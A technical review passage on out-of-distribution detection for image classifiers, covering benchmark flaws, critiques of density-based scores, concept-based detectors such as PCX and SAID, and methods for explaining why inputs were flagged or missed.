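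On Textures, the same calculation makes SAID look worse. A perfect detector would score about 87 on the full dataset, or 90 on a version that omits the four most obviously overlapping categories, where 20% of the pictures are still ID. SAID scores 95.3 and 97.6, respectively. It can exceed the perfect detector only by rating many pictures of ImageNet objects as unfamiliar, which the benchmark scores as correct. This error is understandable, since a close-up of a zebra's stripes does not look much like an ordinary photograph of a zebra. But Textures accounts for much of SAID's lead on the transformer, so part of that lead may come from flags that a user would call wrong.

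To get a cleaner test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and inspected every picture. Their results for each class show that a detector can be nearly useless on some classes, which an average would hide. The best detector they found, Mahalanobis with a vision transformer, accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

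Bitterwolf and colleagues also wrote "unit tests" using simple synthetic images that any detector should reject, such as the plain black, white or grey images that a broken or covered camera can produce. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. With one ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image. Scores based on cosine similarity failed several tests on only 7 models. These results are mildly encouraging for SAID, which uses cosine similarity, and are a reason to test PCX-GMM on plain images before trusting it.

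A benchmark can give a misleading result if its OOD set includes even one class that the model was trained on. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark with this flaw. The AUROC rose from 32.6 to 91.1 after the researchers fixed it.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets would not solve the main problem. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a detector based on distance or density measures whether the input's features are unusual for the training data.

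A version of one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose the water relevance of flamingo pictures follows a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that of the OOD pictures has the same spread around a mean of 2. Both kinds are equally common. A picture with a relevance of 1.5 is unremarkable for a flamingo, so a density score accepts it, but it is 2.7 times as likely to be OOD. A picture with a relevance of −2.5 is very unusual for a flamingo, so the density score flags it, although it is about 1,100 times as likely to be a flamingo as to be OOD. The right answer depends on the ratio

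p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a detector that has seen only ID data knows only the lower half.

This criticism applies to PCX-GMM, whose score is a log-density. Li and colleagues found that a more accurate density can make detection worse. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's activations on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the activations vary. Detection steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit steadily worsened.

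Dreyer and colleagues found the opposite for relevances. PCX-GMM, which uses covariances, beat PCX-E on all three datasets, by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10. Relevances may behave differently from activations. The two studies also used different OOD data, and Li and colleagues' argument implies that the best distance measure depends on the OOD data. So neither result settles whether covariances would help PCX on near-OOD pictures.

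Their second objection is that the features may not contain the information needed to distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ImageNet and OOD activations. The classifier still confused some images on difficult datasets, even though it had labelled OOD examples, which no real detector has. Larger models reduced the overlap between the two sets of activations only slowly, and even a very large one, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

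They also tested several popular remedies:

- **Combining scores.** Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some models on Textures but brought no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. This weakens the case for combining PCX with energy, though nobody has tried that particular pair.
- **Training on examples of OOD data.** Teaching a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about such examples improved detection on most datasets of new classes. But its accuracy on known classes with covariate shift fell by more than 10%.
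- **Adding a class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

One reasonable reply is that the linear classifier gives only an estimate of what a detector could achieve, because it uses a single layer and a flat boundary. Another is that SAID also uses earlier layers, which contain information that the last layer has lost. The second reply works well for textures and corrupted photographs, but it is weak for new classes such as those in NINCO, where SAID's most informative layer was the last.

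Some failures also come from bad benchmarks rather than the approach, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable*, though the paper accepts that a gap remains between detectors trained only on in-distribution data and those exposed to out-of-distribution data.

Finally, whether an input's features are unusual may be close to what a user wants to know. If the pattern of concepts behind a prediction was rare in the training data, there is little evidence that the prediction is right, whatever distribution the image came from. But an OOD input can also produce a normal pattern. If a classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks gives a dog the same features as a typical cat, no score computed from those features can warn the user.

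### Other concept-based detectors

*Sparsity as a Key* detects OOD inputs by applying a top-k sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a vision transformer's class token, a list of numbers that summarises the whole picture. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* also reports that SAE features can be used for OOD detection.

It is unclear whether the autoencoders themselves improve accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on language models, in tasks where a classifier recognises a concept from the model's activations under difficult conditions, including covariate shift. The autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. The task differs from OOD detection, but the result is another reason to compare SAID with simpler detectors that use the same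 layers.

Vision-language models offer a different approach, because a user can describe the known classes in words. The basic method, maximum concept matching, uses CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to each class name, turns the similarities into shares with a softmax, and takes the largest share as the score. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes an extension that also lists concepts outside the known classes:

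score = similarity to the known classes / similarity to all listed concepts

Suppose the known classes are "flamingo" and "spoonbill", and a picture of a heron gets weights of 3 and 2 for them. With only these two classes, "flamingo" gets a share of 3/5, or 60%, which is not obviously low. If we add the concepts "heron" and "stork", with weights of 10 and 5, the known classes together get 5/20, or 25%. The extra concepts help because the picture matches them better than it matches either known class.

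Other versions differ mainly in the words they use. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions CLIPN, which adds negated descriptions, and SimLabel, which checks whether a picture also matches related labels. *ClusterMine* (2025) collects its concepts from large bodies of text, so it needs no labels.

Vision-language models have seen a far wider range of pictures than an ImageNet classifier, so they are more likely to have learned what distinguishes a dog from a cat. This partly answers Li and colleagues' second objection, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* argues that detectors based on these models are better than those that use only images. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' earlier tests, CLIP without further training did well on the synthetic unit tests but could not match ImageNet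 classifiers on NINCO.

In PCX and SAID, a concept is part of the classifier under inspection, so a low score gives information about how that classifier reached its answer. In a detector based on CLIP, the concepts are words that are compared with the picture, and the classifier's internals are not used. Such a detector can recognise a heron that the classifier calls a flamingo, but it cannot show that the classifier relied on the water.

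All these results come from photographs, and detectors can do much worse on other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. The best detector that needed no OOD examples had an average AUROC of 53.1, barely better than chance. PCX and SAID would need changes before they could be tested on these networks, because they compare each input with the prototypes of its predicted class, and these networks predict a number instead of a class.

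## Explaining why an input was flagged or missed

A flag shows only that an input's score was below the threshold. To act on it, a reviewer also needs to know what was unusual about the input, which could be a heron labelled "flamingo" or a real flamingo behind a fence. When a detector misses an OOD input, a developer needs to know what made the input look normal.

### Differences from the nearest prototype

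PCX builds its explanation from the same numbers as its score. If ν lists the concept relevances of a prediction and μ is the nearest prototype, the difference vector is

Δ = ν − μ

A large positive entry means the model overused that concept, and a large negative entry means the model underused it. For the heron in the earlier example, a reviewer would see a "flamingo" with too little red and too much water.

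Dreyer and colleagues show the input next to the picture for its nearest prototype. Below, they list the three concepts that matter most to either one and the two whose relevance differs most, each with example pictures. The table summarises four of their examples and one from the car detector that Heydari and colleagues examined. PCX flagged all five inputs:

| Input | Prediction | Overused | Underused |
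|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich behind a fence | Correct | Fence | Shape of the head |
| Ambulance in very low resolution | Correct | Blur | Vehicle side with black windows |
| Stuffed or model eagle hanging in a room | Correct | – | Yellow beak, surroundings |
| Orange cat asleep on a jaguar-print blanket | Correct | Cat and jaguar features | Cat eyes and heads |
| Window on a roof | Wrong ("car") | White side windows of vehicles | – |

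The differences do not show whether a prediction is right. "White side windows of vehicles" sounds like good evidence for a car, but a reader can only discover the roof by looking at the photograph. The list is most useful for deciding what to check in the photograph.

A flag on a correct prediction can be informative. In one flagged image, an ostrich's head and neck are visible, as in the prototype, but a fence was also highly relevant to the prediction. If the fence raised the "ostrich" score, the network may have learned a rare shortcut from photographs taken in zoos.

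The comparison can mislead if the prototype represents its class poorly. The sleeping cat belongs to ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, but its nearest prototype was a tiger because the training data contain mislabelled tigers. A reviewer who didn't know this could mistake a difference between cats and tigers for a fault in the prediction.

Normalisation can also make a concept look underused even though its contribution hasn't changed. Suppose the head and neck of an ostrich normally contribute 6 and 4 to the score, giving relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If a fence adds 10, the relevances become 0.3 for the head, 0.2 for the neck and 0.5 for the fence, so the head and neck look underused. It is therefore safer to start with the overused concepts and check the unnormalised relevances before concluding that something is missing.

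A reviewer can also compare the input with other classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* does this with training pictures instead of prototypes. Its method retrieves the nearest pictures from the predicted class and from every other class, and sorts those from the other classes by distance. If none of the retrieved pictures resembles the input, the input probably shows something new. If pictures from another class resemble it closely, the classifier may have confused two known classes.

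### Unusual combinations of concepts

A list of single concepts can omit the reason for a flag, because the PCX-GMM score also depends on how concepts vary together. Suppose the relevances of "eye" and "beak" have a correlation of 0.8 in close-ups of flamingos, so pictures with more of one usually have more of the other. We measure both in standard deviations from the prototype, which makes each variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

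d² = 2.78 Δ₁² + 2.78 Δ₂² − 4.44 Δ₁Δ₂

The last term depends on both deviations together. A picture with the deviations (1, 1) has more eye and more beak than usual, and its squared distance is 2.78 + 2.78 − 4.44, or about 1.1. A picture with the deviations (1, −1) has more eye but less beak, so the last term changes sign and the squared distance is 2.78 + 2.78 + 4.44, or 10.

Each concept is only one standard deviation from normal in both pictures, so neither entry in the difference vector looks unusual. But if the relevances are Gaussian, about 57% of ordinary close-ups are at least as far from the prototype as the first picture, and 0.7% are at least as far as the second. A threshold that flags 5% of ID pictures would flag only the second.

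Dreyer and colleagues describe how to split the distance into terms for single concepts and for pairs of concepts, but their examples compare concepts one at a time. A layer with 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, so a useful display would have to show only the few pairs with the largest terms.

Covariances can also make a detector miss an obvious anomaly, because a deviation counts for less in a direction along which the features usually vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues think this is why many detectors miss certain marks on medical images. With a classifier of skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. They tested 40 detectors, including PCX, and most did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on.

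The researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of the photographs to check that colour was responsible. The colour differences lay mostly in directions that vary a lot in the training data, and removing these directions reduced the problem for several detectors that use hidden layers. It therefore makes sense to look at the plain difference vector as well as the score for a missed input, because the vector still shows large differences that the covariance has discounted.

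### A missed input that exposed a shortcut

One of PCX's mistakes revealed a fault in the classifier. Dreyer and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and tested it on pictures from LSUN, a dataset of scenes. The network labelled one blurry scene "Windsor tie", a kind of necktie, and PCX accepted the image as in-distribution.

Comparing the scene with its nearest prototype showed that a "blur" concept was the most relevant one for the scene and also highly relevant for the prototype. Many training pictures in the Windsor tie class have low resolution, and two of the class's eight prototypes rely heavily on blur. The network had learned to treat blur as a sign of a Windsor tie, so a blurry picture with no tie in it looked like a normal member of the class.

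Blur led PCX to flag a correct ambulance prediction, because the nearest ambulance prototype was sharp. It also led PCX to accept a wrong prediction of "tie", because blur was common among the tie images.

To explain a missed input, a developer should therefore look first at the concepts it shares with the prototype. If the most important shared concept has nothing to do with the class, it may be a shortcut. To test whether the network depends on blur, the developer could blur sharp pictures of other classes and count how many the network then classifies as "Windsor tie".

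This is a single example, and the researchers found it because they already knew the scene was OOD. In ordinary use, nobody knows which accepted inputs are mistakes. A developer could instead run a set of known OOD pictures through the system, group the accepted ones by their nearest prototype, and start by examining the prototypes with the most pictures.

### Explaining a detector that does not use concepts

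PCX can explain only its own score. Choi and colleagues developed a method for explaining any existing detector that scores inputs using a classifier's activations or outputs. It learns a set of concepts and tests whether they contain the information that the detector uses:

1. Take the activations of one layer and compute how strongly each concept is present in them.
2. Use a small neural network to rebuild the activations from these concept scores alone.
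3. Run the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activations, and let the detector compute its score as usual.
4. Compare the detector's performance with its performance on the original activations.

The comparison gives the detection completeness:

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt activations − 50%) / (original AUROC − 50%)

If a detector's AUROC falls from 90% to 81% when it uses the rebuilt activations, its detection completeness is 31/40, or about 0.78.

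Choi and colleagues tested five detectors with a classifier of 50 kinds of animal. They compared concepts learned only for the classifier, using the earlier method by Yeh and colleagues, with concepts learned for the classifier and the detector together. The table gives the detection completeness for three of the detectors on two OOD datasets:

| Detector | Places: classifier only | Places: full objective | Textures: classifier only | Textures: full objective |
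|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |

The concepts learned only for the classifier preserved at least 97% of its above-chance accuracy, so they looked nearly complete by the usual measure. But they lost between a quarter and almost half of the detectors' ability to identify out-of-distribution inputs. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while a detector may use more information. If rebuilding the activations halved every logit, for example, the predicted class would stay the same but the energy score would change.

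The full objective adds three requirements. The rebuilt activations should be close to the originals, the detector should give each picture nearly the same score with both, and the concepts should have high separability. Concept separability measures how clearly the concept scores of accepted pictures differ from those of flagged ones. For the pictures assigned to one class, it is

(m_flagged − m_accepted)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m_flagged − m_accepted)

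where each m is the mean list of concept scores for a group and S measures the spread within the groups. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance. Without good separability, a chart of concept scores could look much the same for accepted and flagged pictures, even if the detection completeness was high.

These goals can conflict. Weighting separability heavily lowered completeness and made the concepts harder to recognise. The full objective also left more concepts for a person to read. In one comparison, it left 100 after duplicates were removed, compared with 44 for the classifier-only method.

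Choi and colleagues find the most important concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. A concept's value is the average amount it raises the detection completeness for a class when added to a set of other concepts. Suppose "fur" alone gives a completeness of 0.5, "face" alone gives 0.3 and both together give 0.7. Fur adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after face, so its value is 0.45. Face adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after fur, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the total of 0.7.

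### What the explanations showed for collies

For pictures that the classifier labelled "collie", the most important concepts for the energy detector looked like "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". Choi and colleagues averaged the concept scores of in-distribution pictures that the detector had correctly accepted, and compared the scores of individual inputs with this average.

The detector wrongly accepted one picture from Places, a dataset of scenes. The picture's score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a normal collie's, and it did show something furry, so the researchers consider the mistake understandable. A user would learn from this that fur in a scene can be enough for the detector to accept it as a collie.

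The detector also flagged a photograph of a horse. Horses were among the training classes, so this counted as a false alarm, but the classifier had labelled the horse "collie". The image's concept scores did not fit the collie profile, and they did not fit the horse profile well either. Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with black and white hair to the training data. They found that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of detector errors, so it makes sense to check the predicted class before looking for a fault in the detector.

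The explanation describes a detector that runs on rebuilt activations, and this detector may score a particular picture differently from the original detector. A sensible precaution is to compare the two scores for that picture and ignore the explanation if they are far apart.

The method also needs auxiliary OOD pictures to learn its concepts, even when the detector needs none. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO, chosen to exclude the 50 animals. When they used heavily altered training pictures instead, the energy detector's completeness was almost the same, at 0.940 on Places and 0.927 on Textures. This substitute looks promising for applications where OOD data are hard to get, though they tried it with only one detector.

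### Checking whether active concepts fit the picture

When Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether SAE labels fit a picture, they also wanted to see how unfamiliar inputs affect a network. They used 200 in-distribution pictures from 40 ImageNet classes, 200 pictures of new classes and 200 with covariate shift, and checked the three most active features in each layer. They report two measures:

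- **Concept agreement** is the share of labels that fit.
- **Layer agreement** is the share of layers in which at least one of the three labels fits.

Layer agreement is much easier to achieve than concept agreement. If each label had an independent 50% chance of fitting, concept agreement would be 50% and layer agreement 87.5%.

The gap in agreement between in-distribution and OOD pictures was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues warn against concluding that those layers cause the problem, because a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference that arose earlier. Finding the source would require an intervention, such as replacing one layer's activations and checking whether the later mismatches disappear.

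Concept agreement also doesn't explain why SAID flagged a particular picture, since SAID's score doesn't use the feature labels. Suppose the features "pink feathers", "long legs" and "grey feathers" have mean activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 for flamingos. A heron labelled "flamingo" has activations of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Both of its active features have labels that fit the picture, so concept agreement is 100%. But its cosine similarity to the class mean is only 0.36, because "long legs" is the only feature active in both.

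A better explanation would split the cosine similarity into one term per feature. In this example, "long legs" contributes the entire 0.36. The explanation would also list features that are strong in the class mean but absent from the input, such as the pink feathers. This would give SAID users much the same information as PCX's difference vector.

### Explaining a shift in a whole dataset

When a detector suddenly flags many more inputs, finding out what has changed in the data is more useful than explaining the inputs one by one, which is slow. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, compare two datasets by assigning every sample to its nearest prototype. For each prototype, they calculate how much its share of the samples and the average distance to it differ between the datasets.

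Comparing the two numbers can help distinguish between different kinds of change. Suppose 60% of a system's flamingo pictures used to be closest to the prototype for birds in water and 40% to the one for close-ups. If the shares change to 90% and 10% while the distances stay the same, the system is probably getting the same kinds of pictures in different proportions. If the shares stay the same but the average distance to both prototypes doubles, something that affects all the pictures, such as the camera, has probably changed.

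Babbar and colleagues applied this to heart signals, comparing 16,058 smartwatch recordings with 3,000 synthetic ones. The distances were similar, so the synthetic signals looked fairly realistic, but two types of real signal were too rare in the synthetic data and a third was too common. The researchers suggest making the simulated noise more varied.

In another version of the method, a network learns to tell the datasets apart, and its prototypes show what is typical of each. Applied to 928 recordings of human speech and 864 of synthetic speech, this revealed a difference the researchers had not been able to hear. Some of the human prototypes were silences, because people tended to pause before speaking, while the synthetic voices started at once. This pause is a likely shortcut, since a detector of synthetic speech trained on these recordings could rely on it.

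The same version identified tissue density as the main difference between two sets of mammograms, and did so again on five resamples of the data. The researchers had built the sets to differ in density, so this result shows that the method can recover a large, known difference, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find subtle ones.

PCX prototypes would suit this kind of monitoring because PCX already assigns every prediction to a prototype. The comparison would show changes in how the model makes predictions, but not changes in the data that don't affect the chosen concepts.

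### Do the explanations help a reviewer?

There seems to be no published test of whether people make better decisions about flagged inputs when they see explanations from PCX, SAID or Choi and colleagues' method. The evidence consists of examples the developers selected and measures that don't involve people, such as detection completeness. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) addresses the related question of how unfamiliar inputs and interactive explanations affect decisions people make with AI help.

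Choi and colleagues call a user study the ultimate way to evaluate explanations, but they did not run one. They argue that such a study would be harder for an OOD detector than for a classifier. People know roughly which features should identify a collie, so they can compare a classifier's explanation with their expectations. To judge whether a detector was right to flag an image, they would need to know the full range of normal collies, which a few example pictures can't convey.

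Research on other kinds of explanations gives little reason to assume a benefit. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that people who saw explanations detected a model's wrong decisions often in one study, about half the time in another and less often in a third. It also cites a study in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts' performance. That is a concern for medical images, which experts would review.

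Explanations may also be less reliable on the inputs that a detector flags. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) cites earlier work on language models in which explanations became less plausible on data from a new domain. Concept-based explanations could have the same weakness, because an unfamiliar input can activate a concept that it does not contain. For example, the roof window activated "white side windows of vehicles", which would have misled a reviewer who saw only that name.

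A useful experiment would give reviewers three kinds of flagged inputs: correct predictions, misclassified pictures of known classes, and true OOD inputs. One group would see only the flag, a second would also see the nearest prototype's picture, and a third would see the overused and underused concepts as well. The researchers would record how often each group correctly accepted or rejected the prediction, and how long it took. The second group matters because, in the study of Peeky and Stretchy, people did much better with a plain grid of pictures than with discovered concepts.
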